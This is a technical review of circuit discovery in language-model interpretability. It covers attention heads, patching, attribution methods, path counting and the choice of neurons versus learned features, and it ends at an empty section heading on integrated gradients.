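# Finding the small circuit behind a model behaviour by ranking paths through features, heads and layers

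## Circuits, paths and what makes an analysis local

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as tokens (words and word fragments) and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which calculations inside the network produce those scores. In circuit discovery, a branch of this field, researchers pick a single behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the small part of the network that accounts for it.

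Much of this work uses GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, because it is tiny by current standards. Each of its 12 layers has 12 attention heads and one multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, so a researcher can examine all 156 heads and MLP blocks one by one. Larger language models mostly follow the same plan with more layers and more heads.

### The residual stream and the attention heads

At every token position the model holds a vector, a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 small. The vector starts out as the token's embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token plus another for its position. Each layer then adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. With $x_l$ for the stream as it enters layer $l$, and leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, one layer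 does this:

$$x_l^{\text{mid}} = x_l + \sum_{h=1}^{12} \text{head}_{l,h}(x_l), \qquad x_{l+1} = x_l^{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}_l(x_l^{\text{mid}})$$

Components only add to the residual stream, so each contribution remains there as input for all later components unless one of them cancels it by adding its negative. A head in layer 2 can therefore feed a head in layer 11 directly, whatever the layers in between do.

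An MLP block works on one position at a time. Only attention heads move information between positions, and Elhage and colleagues showed that a head's work splits into two separable operations. One determines where the information comes from. For the current position $i$ and each position $j$ up to and including it, the head computes a score $x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j$, in which the vector at $i$ supplies the "query" and the vector at $j$ the "key". A softmax function turns the scores into weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and these weights are the attention pattern. The other operation determines what the head copies. It multiplies the vector at each source position by a second matrix, $W_{OV}$ (for "output" and "value"), and adds up the results according to the weights:

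$$\text{head}(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j$$

If the attention pattern is held fixed, the head's output is a linear function of the residual stream, because all the non-linearity is in the QK part.

After the last layer the model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row $u$ for each token in the vocabulary. The resulting scores are the logits, and another softmax turns them into probabilities. The final vector is a sum of 157 terms (the embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs), so with the normalisation's scale held fixed every logit is a sum of 157 terms as well. The same goes for the logit difference between two candidate tokens:

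$$\text{logit}(\textit{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\textit{John}) = (u_{\textit{Mary}} - u_{\textit{John}}) \cdot \sum_{c=1}^{157} \text{output}_c$$

Here the outputs include the scale. This sum already ranks the components by what they add directly to the answer. It doesn't explain why a head in layer 9 produced its output, which requires tracing the head's inputs back through earlier layers.

### Three test behaviours

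Three simple behaviours recur throughout this literature, partly because researchers had worked out much of the mechanism behind each by hand before automatic methods arrived.

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the repeated one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. A model can solve the task simply by finding the names, discarding the one that occurs twice and outputting the one that is left. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads that carry out roughly these steps.

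The greater-than task uses sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where any sensible continuation is a two-digit number above 32. Because many answers are right, Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, measured the total probability of all later years minus that of the rest, since a difference between two logits would not capture the behaviour well. GPT-2 small scored 81.7%. Attention heads carry the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP blocks of the last four layers do most of the comparing. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* later reused the task to test finer-grained tracing.

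Induction means continuing a sequence that has occurred before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, uses the sequence ABCAB, after which the model should predict C. This takes two heads in different layers. A previous-token head in the earlier layer copies into each position some information about the token just before it, so the position of C contains information about B. An induction head in the later layer then attends from the second B to that position and copies C. A single layer is not enough, as *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) points out, because C and the second B initially share no information. Induction does not depend on the meaning of the tokens, and *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

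A tracing method has to handle something different in each of the three tasks. The known IOI circuit consists of heads, greater-than depends heavily on MLP blocks, and in induction the decisive information enters a head's key, where it changes the attention pattern but is not copied to the output.

### Features, circuits and ablation

A component is any part of the model that a researcher chooses to score, from a single neuron to a whole layer. Heads and MLP blocks are convenient units because they are already separate parts of the architecture, but each takes part in many unrelated behaviours. Many researchers therefore work with features, which are directions in the model's activations that tend to represent one recognisable thing, such as French text or a two-digit number.

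Features have to be learned. A sparse autoencoder is a small auxiliary network that represents an activation vector as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the vector from them. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises the use of many features at once. A transcoder has a similar design, but it learns to predict an MLP block's output from the block's input, so its features stand in for the block's calculation. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a variant of transcoders to follow one feature's effect on another directly through the MLP blocks.

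Once the components are chosen, the model can be treated as a graph. An edge is a direct connection from one component's output to another's input through the residual stream. A path is a chain of edges from an input token or chosen feature to the output under study. A circuit is the set of components and edges said to produce a given behaviour. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) recounts that "circuit" originally meant connections between features, and that later studies extended the term to heads and MLP blocks.

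Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, use "circuit" for any sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance, and accept that the result depends on the graph, the search method and the test. They ran one discovery method repeatedly on a sequence-copying task in five models and got circuits with different edges that did the same job, so it is safer to speak of "a circuit" for a behaviour than "the circuit".

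To test whether a component belongs in a circuit, researchers replace its contribution with another value and see how the output changes. This is called ablation. Replacing the contribution with zero can cause problems because later components may rely on its usual value, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. They instead replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names. The average preserves what those sentences share, such as their grammar, and removes what varies between them.

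A third option is to take the replacement from a counterfactual prompt, which matches the original except for the detail under study. Hanna and colleagues changed the last two digits of the start year, such as 32, to 01. A component that normally favours years after 32 will then favour years after 01, and the damage to the model's answer shows how much that component mattered.

### Counting edges and paths

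GPT-2 small has few enough edges to list. The counts below treat the embedding, each head, each MLP block and the logits as single components and ignore token positions.

| Type of edge | One input per head | Separate query, key and value inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Head to a head in a later layer | 9,504 | 28,512 |
| Embedding or MLP block to a later head | 936 | 2,808 |
| Head to an MLP block in the same or a later layer | 936 | 936 |
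| Embedding or MLP block to a later MLP block | 78 | 78 |
| Any component to the logits | 157 | 157 |
| Total | 11,611 | 32,491 |

The first row counts the 66 ways to choose two different layers out of 12, multiplied by the 12 × 12 pairs of heads for each choice. In the second row, the embedding feeds all 144 heads, and each MLP block feeds the 12 heads of every later layer, which adds 12 × 66 = 792 edges. The third row has 78 layer combinations instead of 66, because a head also feeds the MLP block of its own layer, with 12 heads for each combination. The fourth row has 12 edges from the embedding and 66 between MLP blocks. Splitting each head's input into query, key and value triples the number of edges that end at heads, which brings the total to the 32,491 that *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) derives. With the same split, *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic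 Interpretability* (2023) counts 262 edges in Hanna and colleagues' greater-than circuit.

Each added layer multiplies the number of paths, whereas it only adds to the number of edges. In each layer, a path can pass through any one of the 12 heads or skip them all, and then pass through the MLP block or skip it. That gives 13 × 2 = 26 options per layer, and 26<sup>12</sup>, or about 10<sup>17</sup>, paths over 12 layers. A computer that scored a million paths a second would need some 3,000 years to score them all. If it also matters whether a path enters a head as query, key or value, the options per layer rise to 37 × 2 = 74 and the total to nearly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup>.

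Elhage and colleagues write a model without MLP blocks as a product with one factor per layer, then multiply it out to get one term for each path. For two layers with attention patterns held fixed, (1 + *a*)(1 + *b*) becomes 1 + *a* + *b* + *ab*. These terms are the direct route, a route through each layer alone, and a route through both. The output of such a model is exactly the sum of its paths. This no longer holds with MLP blocks, because the effect of two inputs together need not equal the sum of their separate effects. A path's contribution then depends on how one defines it.

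Edge scores cannot replace path scores, because one edge lies on a great many paths. The direct edge from the third layer's MLP block to the ninth's, for example, lies on about 154 million. Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, object to edge-by-edge methods because an edge's score mixes in contributions from paths that nobody meant to measure.

Paths can also cancel each other out. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) describes a toy network in which, for some inputs, one neuron lowers the output directly and raises it by the same amount through another neuron. The neuron's total contribution is then zero, so an analysis that scored only neurons would discard it.

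Path rankings are useful, and practical methods produce them without examining most paths. Brunello and colleagues start at the logits and extend only the partial paths whose contribution passes a threshold. Discarding a partial path also discards all its extensions, including any that would have scored well. Liu and colleagues avoid that risk with a search that is guaranteed to return the strongest paths under their definition. It ran on a laptop for a 12-layer network with about 10<sup>28</sup> paths, but that network classified images of digits and had no attention heads.

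### Local and complete analyses

"Local" has two meanings in this field, and they are easy to run together.

An analysis can be local to a target, meaning that it starts from one output, or one feature inside the model, and works backwards to whatever affected it. Wang and colleagues did this by first finding the heads that directly affect the logits, then the heads that affect those heads. This kind of analysis leaves out components that don't affect the target, even if they are vital to something else the model does.

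An analysis can also be local to a prompt, meaning that it holds for one input or a narrow set of similar inputs. To make their attribution graphs, for example, Ameisen and colleagues build a substitute model out of transcoder features for each prompt. They fix the attention patterns and normalisation at their values on that prompt, and add correction terms so that the substitute's output exactly matches the original model's. They compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which is close to a function near one point but can diverge from it elsewhere. *Query Circuits* (2025) similarly distinguishes circuits for a single user prompt from circuits for a whole capability.

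Wang and colleagues' circuit has one target but averages over many sentences, while an attribution graph usually has one target and one prompt. "Local circuit" usually means a circuit that is local in both target and prompt, traced back from one output or feature on one prompt or a narrow set of prompts.

*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) argues that circuits are stable structures in the model's weights, and that the components that identify Mary also identify Alice. The weights are the same for every prompt, but the attention patterns and active features change with the input, and so does the amount each path carries. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which circuits traced separately for individual IOI prompts fell into families. This suggests that a task has more than one circuit, but fewer than one per prompt.

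A complete analysis accounts for every edge or path in a stated graph, either keeping it or ruling it out. The best-known method is path patching, which replaces what travels along chosen paths and leaves the rest alone. Testing each edge separately takes one run of the model per edge, as *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) notes, so GPT-2 small needs 11,611 runs for each prompt. That is feasible, but the number of runs grows quickly with a finer graph or a bigger model. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts token positions separately and reports an average of about 593,000 edges for one type of IOI prompt in GPT-2 small, and 25.7 million in Llama-3-8B, Meta's eight-billion-parameter model. In graphs of features, even short prompts can produce millions of edges, according to Ameisen and colleagues.

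A circuit is found in a stated graph, and the choice of graph limits what the search can find. Wang and colleagues searched only among attention heads and left the MLP blocks running. Removing any single MLP block after the first did little harm to the behaviour, but removing all of them together destroyed it. Even if the search had tested every head and every connection between heads, it would have been complete only for the graph of attention heads.

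An analysis can also be complete in this sense while being local to a prompt, since one can test every edge on a single sentence. Liu and colleagues use "complete" differently, to mean that the contributions of all the paths add up exactly to the change in the output. Their definition guarantees this even if one has examined only a few of the paths.

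## Choosing the behaviour, the contrast and the units

Before scoring any path, a researcher has to choose a number that measures the behaviour, something to compare the prompt with, a set of prompts, and the components to score. Each choice can change which paths rank highest.

### Measuring the behaviour

For IOI the usual measure is the logit difference between the two names, which doesn't reflect anything that affects both names equally. Suppose "Mary" has a logit of 5, "John" has 2, and all other tokens together are as likely as "Mary". A component that adds 2 to both names' logits raises the probability of "Mary" from 49% to 84%, but the logit difference stays at 3. It's fine to ignore this component when explaining why the model chose Mary over John, but it may be the most important one for explaining why the model produced a name at all.

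Probability picks up such effects, and it suits tasks with many right answers, such as greater-than. But the softmax flattens out near 0% and 100%. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 98% to only 99.7%. A component can therefore look unimportant because the token's probability was already near 100%.

Researchers can also compare the probabilities of all next tokens at once, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. With $p_t$ for the probability of token $t$ in the normal run and $q_t$ for its probability after some intervention, this is

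$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \sum_t p_t \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

The divergence is convenient because it doesn't require naming a right answer in advance. But it also counts changes unrelated to the behaviour, such as a shift in probability from "the" to "a". And because it is never negative, it doesn't distinguish a component that supports the right answer from one that opposes it.

That distinction matters in IOI, where a few heads lower the logit of the right name. These heads have negative scores under the logit difference, so ranking by absolute size keeps them, but keeping only the largest positive scores discards them. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, recovered these heads and reported that earlier automatic methods had struggled to do so.

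Some prompts have no obvious wrong answer to subtract. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for the capital of the state containing Dallas and traced the sum of its five highest logits, following Ameisen and colleagues. The resulting circuit contained neurons that promote capital cities in general as well as neurons that promote "Austin". If they had traced the difference between the logits for Austin and another state capital, the contributions of the general neurons would mostly have cancelled out. But tracing the sum can't show why Austin scored higher than the other four candidates.

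Averaging any of these measures over prompts can hide failures. A circuit that doubles the model's logit difference on half the prompts and has a difference of zero on the other half can match the model's average exactly. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* reports the usual ratio of scores and also how often the circuit's top token matches the full model's. The match rate catches such failures, but it doesn't measure the gap between the top two tokens.

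### Choosing a contrast

Without a contrasting prompt, a trace returns everything that contributed to the answer, including components that the model uses for almost any sentence. Ferrando and Voita (2024) showed this in *Information Flow Routes*, using a search that works back from the output on a single prompt. On IOI sentences in GPT-2 small, the search found mostly the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified, plus several others that turned up on nearly every sentence. Ferrando and Voita then ran it on sentences with three different names. Taking the difference in how often each head appeared in the two sets removed the generic heads.

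The contrast also removed the previous-token heads, although they belong to the IOI circuit, because sentences with three names use them too. A contrast isolates only what differs between two prompts, so it can miss components that the behaviour needs.

The result also depends on the contrast. For the greater-than task, Hanna and colleagues used start years ending in 01 as the contrast. When Ferrando and Voita did the same, all the heads that mattered for the original prompts also mattered for the contrast prompts, so the contrast singled out very little. With start years ending in 00, the greater-than heads became clearly less important. Their explanation is that a year ending in 01 still requires a comparison, because 00 would be too early, whereas no two-digit number comes before 00.

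Ferrando and Voita conclude that patching is fragile because its results depend on a template that a person has to choose. But their test does not show that Hanna and colleagues found the wrong heads, because it compared how often each head was in use, while Hanna and colleagues replaced activations and measured the damage. A head that carries "32" on the original prompt and "01" on the contrast is in use on both, so comparing use misses it, but swapping its output makes the model favour years after 01. The 01 contrast is therefore good for finding what carries the year, while the 00 contrast is better for finding what the model uses only when it has to compare.

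Attribution methods have a similar choice built into their formulas. Arora and colleagues score a neuron by multiplying its activation by a gradient $g$, which is the rate at which the measure changes with that activation. With $v(x)$ for the activation on the original prompt and $v(x')$ for the activation on the counterfactual, the two versions are

$$\text{paired: } \big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\, g \qquad\qquad \text{unpaired: } v(x)\, g$$

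If a neuron's activation is 4.0 on "The parents" and 3.9 on "The parent", its paired score is only 0.1*g, whereas its unpaired score is 4*g. The unpaired score works on ordinary text, which often has no obvious matching counterfactual. In experiments on subject–verb agreement, it still found small, faithful circuits of neurons. However, the measure in those experiments still supplied a contrast, because it was the logit difference between two forms of the verb, such as "are" and "is", so anything that favoured both forms equally cancelled out.

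Sometimes several counterfactuals are equally reasonable. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* tests for gender bias with sentences like "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them", followed by a question about whom the pronoun refers to. Changing the pronoun would bring out different components from changing the professions. To avoid depending on a single counterfactual, the study replaced activations with their average over four types of prompt.

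### One prompt or many

Most circuit studies score each edge on hundreds of prompts and average the scores. Averaging reduces noise but assumes the model handles all the prompts in the same way. Two studies from 2026 tested that assumption and reached conclusions that seem contradictory at first.

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) mixed tasks that have little in common. One was addition, with prompts like "10 + 50 =". Another was entity binding, where the model reads which box each object is in and must then name the object in one of the boxes. They ranked the edges of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on each task separately and on a half-and-half mixture, kept the top 5% each time, and measured faithfulness on a scale where 1 matches the full model and 0 is no better than ablating everything.

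| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The procedure seems to have combined two circuits, one for addition and one for entity binding. About 15% of the mixed circuit's edges appear only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. Judged by faithfulness alone, the mixed circuit would look like one mechanism that handles both tasks.

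Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the grammar, complexity or subject matter but not the task. Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. They tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked about as well on a second variant as the second variant's own circuit did. They compared a total of 136 pairs of variants across three models.

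| Task | Works in both directions | Works in one direction | Works in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs worked in both directions. For example, in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for retrieving the first item in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts, but 0.27 when the model had to retrieve the eighth item. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly describe that task. A one-way result is ambiguous because one mechanism may contain the other or the two may only overlap. The seven pairs that failed both ways are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms, and four of them come from IOI.

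In their sequence-copying study, Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were. They sorted the vocabulary into four bands by frequency in the training data and added a control that sampled tokens at their natural frequencies. They extracted three circuits per condition in each of five models, which ranged from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, for a total of 75 circuits.

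Although the circuits looked specialised, and those for rare tokens were larger, edges found only for one band also helped on the others. In every model except the smallest, a core of edges common to most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call the mismatch "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small models to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another, and the tests distinguished the two mechanisms. On the copying task, the tests would probably not have detected differences in accuracy smaller than about 1 to 3 percentage points.

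The two studies agree better than their conclusions suggest. Sequence completion is close to the copying task, and all nine sequence-completion pairs in Rai and colleagues' results worked in both directions. Their results also confirm that comparing lists of edges is a poor test of whether two circuits represent different mechanisms. To find that out, one has to run each circuit on the other's prompts. The median overlap between two circuits, meaning the share of all their edges that both contain, was 0.54 for pairs that worked both ways and 0.55 for pairs that worked only one way. It was 0.45 for pairs that failed both ways, but that group is tiny.

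Tracing a single prompt avoids mixing mechanisms, but the resulting ranking may reflect accidents of wording, because gradient-based scores vary widely between inputs. As a compromise, Rai and colleagues propose scoring every prompt separately, grouping prompts with similar edge scores, and averaging only within each group. They treat the groups as hypotheses to test. Franco and colleagues found families of IOI prompts using a tracing method called ACC++, which suggests that such groups exist.

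### Matching token positions

A head can do different things at different tokens, so adding up scores over a whole prompt can mislead. An edge that scores +100 at one position and −100 at another gets a total of zero. Adding can also overrate an edge with a small effect at many positions, ranking it above one with a large effect at a single position.

*Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* measured both errors on IOI in GPT-2 small by comparing edge rankings under different ways of combining scores across positions. Letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, compared with 3.9% when only the sample of prompts changed. Adding up effects across positions, rather than taking the largest, changed 17.5%, compared with 3.6% for a new sample. These errors most affect the strongest edges, which a small circuit is supposed to contain.

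Scoring each position separately solves this if all the prompts have the same layout, as in the greater-than task. On that task, position-aware circuits were about as faithful as ordinary ones but had orders of magnitude fewer edges, because they don't have to include an edge at every position when it matters at only one.

Most prompts don't line up so neatly. "The war lasted" and "The Black Plague lasted" have different lengths, so the fifth token plays a different role in each. To handle this, Wang and colleagues marked five tokens by hand in each IOI sentence, including the two occurrences of the repeated name. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* uses a set of labels, which it calls a schema, to divide the whole prompt into spans, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. It then adds up the scores within each span.

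A language model can write the schema, but it needs some information about the model under study. On the greater-than task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at first put all four digits of the start year into one span. After receiving a list of the tokens the studied model's output was most sensitive to, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as a human designer had done. With that help, its schemas led to circuits about as faithful as those from human schemas. The spans must come in the same order in every prompt, and scores with opposite signs can still cancel within a span.

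### Comparing the units

The choice of components determines how much detail a trace can show. The table compares the options in Llama 3.1 8B. Its counts are for one token position, so a 20-token prompt has 20 times as many candidates.

| Unit | Number of candidates | Readability | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer | 32 | Low, since each does many jobs | None |
| Attention head | 1,024 | Some have a clear role, such as copying names | None |
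| MLP neuron | 458,752 | Disputed, but better when the neuron is strongly active | None |
| Autoencoder feature | About 1 million for each type of activation | Usually good, though features can split or overlap | Yes |
| Transcoder feature | Depends on the transcoder's width | Similar to autoencoder features | Yes |

The autoencoder figure is for dictionaries of 32,768 features, the size Arora and colleagues used. That is eight times the length of the model's activation vectors, which have 4,096 numbers each. Larger dictionaries often have more specific features.

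Reconstruction error is the part of an activation that the learned features fail to reproduce. An autoencoder writes an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \varepsilon$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i$ is how strongly it is active, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon$ is the error. A path through a feature has a label, but a path through $\varepsilon$ does not. If a researcher leaves the error out, the trace no longer describes the original model. If the error stays in, part of the explanation is unreadable. Even a small error can matter if it happens to contain the information that decides the answer.

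In Arora and colleagues' comparison, an error term could join the circuit if its score was high enough, just as a feature could. This is standard practice, but it makes autoencoders look better than they are, because a single error term contains everything the dictionary missed at that point. They also object that one concept can split into several learned features, and that a specific feature can absorb cases a more general one should cover. For instance, a general feature for words starting with S may not activate on "snake" because a snake feature activates instead.

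Transcoders also have a reconstruction error, but it comes from approximating an MLP block's calculation rather than from describing a vector. They show which inputs led to the block's output, which an autoencoder on that output cannot do.

### The evidence for plain neurons

Neurons have no reconstruction error and need no extra training. Researchers long avoided them because many neurons respond to apparently unrelated things, and because earlier comparisons found that neuron circuits were much larger than feature circuits.

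Arora and colleagues argue that those comparisons used the wrong vector, the MLP block's output. A final matrix multiplication has already mixed the neurons together in that vector, so its individual numbers have no special meaning. The activations just before the multiplication are individually meaningful because the block applies its non-linear function to each of them separately. Using these activations made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better attribution method then closed most of the remaining gap with autoencoders, and about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement.

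For the Dallas question, Arora and colleagues' trace returned 257 neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Raising or lowering the activations of five of these groups changed the model's top answer, and suppressing the Texas group made it name capitals of other states. This is good evidence about the 23 neurons, but it leaves most of the circuit unexplained. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret.

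A follow-up, *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), automates the grouping. It compares neurons by which input tokens they respond to and which outputs they affect, then has language models describe each group. It also found a problem with the usual practice of labelling neurons by the words around the places where they fire. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In later layers, the cause was often further back in the text.

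In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, made a broader case for neurons. Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as two "poles", and estimates that roughly 90% of the poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one considers a single job.

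Much of the attention came from comparing this 90% to a 2023 OpenAI project, which had found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable. The older one is for GPT-2 XL, a much earlier model. Using newer tools, Cammarata now estimates that about 70% of that model's 307,200 neurons have one main meaning, based on a sample of 500, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. Better tools and looser criteria may both have contributed to the increase. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*.

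What a neuron adds to the output may be simpler than what activates it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron that adds "John" in response to two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is encouraging for tracing, which follows contributions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, so a circuit may be readable and still contain many neurons.

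Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested how well short descriptions predict what neurons do. It used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLP blocks, called experts. Given a neuron's description, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%.

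Not every model needs as few neurons as that last result suggests. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 models and counted the neurons each had to keep. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons kept fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out an expert that is always active. With it included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule.

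These counts differ from the 200 neurons of the agreement circuit because each set of neurons has to preserve something different. The loss depends on the probability of whatever token comes next in ordinary text, while the agreement circuit only has to preserve the choice between two verb forms. Neurons now look like a reasonable default for a local circuit with a narrow measure. The case for using them is weaker when the goal is to explain everything a model does on a prompt, and Nanda doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture from neurons, according to Hindustan Times.

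### Narrowing from layers to features

A researcher can start with large units and look inside only those that matter. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 attention blocks and 32 MLP blocks. Scoring all 64 and keeping the four highest-scoring blocks of each kind leaves 128 heads and 57,344 neurons to examine, instead of 1,024 and 458,752. The researcher can then use the heads to find where the information comes from and the neurons or features to find what it is.

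Cancellation is a risk here too. If two heads in the same layer contribute +3 and −3 to the logit difference, the attention block scores zero and the search misses both heads. This could easily happen in IOI, where some heads oppose the right answer. It is safer to keep more layers than seem necessary, or to score the heads directly when there are few enough.

In 2024, O'Neill and Bui identified the heads in a circuit using features only as an intermediate step. They trained a small autoencoder on the outputs of all of GPT-2 small's heads, with just 5 to 10 example texts per task. Half were normal prompts, and half were similar prompts with no correct answer, such as an IOI sentence with a third name. For each head and prompt, they recorded only the most active feature. If a head's top features on the normal prompts often did not appear on the others, the head was probably part of the circuit.

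The process took less than 15 seconds. It ranked the heads of three known circuits at least as well as three earlier methods that relied on pruning or ablation, and it needed no measure of the output. But the choice of contrast became more important, and the best results came from counterexamples that closely resembled the normal prompts. The method also finds heads that behave differently on the normal prompts and the counterexamples, but doesn't test whether that difference affects the answer.

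Gradient methods can now score every neuron at once with little compute, so narrowing the candidates matters more for connections than for components. Arora and colleagues kept only the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons before scoring the edges between them, which still left 499,500 pairs of neurons.

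## Scoring a single component or connection

The surest way to measure how much a component matters is to change its output and rerun the model. This is too slow for millions of components, so researchers also use several scores that are faster to compute, each of which leaves something out.

In the formulas below, $M$ is the chosen measure, such as the logit difference. A component's activation is $a$ on the original prompt and $a'$ on the counterfactual prompt.

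### Activation patching

Activation patching starts with a run on the counterfactual prompt, which supplies $a'$. The researcher then runs the model on the original prompt, swaps $a$ for $a'$, and lets all later components recompute their outputs. The score is the resulting change in the measure:

$$\text{effect} = M(\text{original, with } a \text{ replaced by } a') - M(\text{original})$$

If a head has an effect of −1 on an IOI sentence, the logit difference falls by 1 when we replace only that head's output with its output on the counterfactual. The effect includes what the head adds directly to the model's output and what it causes through later components.

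Each component needs its own run of the model. That is manageable for the 156 heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, but not for the 2.7 billion neuron activations that Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted in Google DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt.

A component can also matter but show no effect when patched alone, because another component does the same job. Suppose the output is max(*a*, *b*), and both activations are 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Replacing either one with its counterfactual value leaves the output at 1, but replacing both lowers it to 0. Patching in the opposite direction avoids the problem here, because putting the original value of *a* into the counterfactual run raises the output from 0 to 1.

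In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) found the same kind of redundancy inside attention heads. If a head attends to two positions that hold the same information, lowering the score of one makes the softmax shift weight to the other, so the head's output hardly changes. Attribution patching and its variants mostly try to predict the result of activation patching, so they would miss these backups even if their predictions were perfect.

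### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a fast approximation. It multiplies the change in a component's activation by the gradient of the measure:

$$\text{estimate} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial a}\bigg|_{\text{original}}$$

When an activation has several numbers, the estimate is the sum of each number's change times its gradient. If a head's output changes by 0.5 in a direction with a gradient of −2, and by 0.1 in a direction with a gradient of 3, the estimate is −1 + 0.3 = −0.7.

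The method is fast because a single backward pass, from output to input, gives the gradient for every activation in the model. Two forward passes, one for each prompt, give the activations. These three passes are enough to score every component, whether there are 156 or billions.

The estimate is exact if $M$ is linear between $a$ and $a'$. Otherwise it is reliable only for small changes, and swapping in an activation from another prompt is often a large change.

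Attribution patching also fails when the gradient at the original prompt is zero or near zero. The KL divergence between the model's normal output and itself is zero, its minimum, so its gradient there is also zero. Every component then gets a score of zero, as Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) point out in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) describes a similar problem in a small transformer trained from five random starting points. The correlation between attribution patching scores and measured effects ranged from −0.63 to 0.59, apparently because the gradients at the end of training were small and mostly noise.

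### Saturation and integrated gradients

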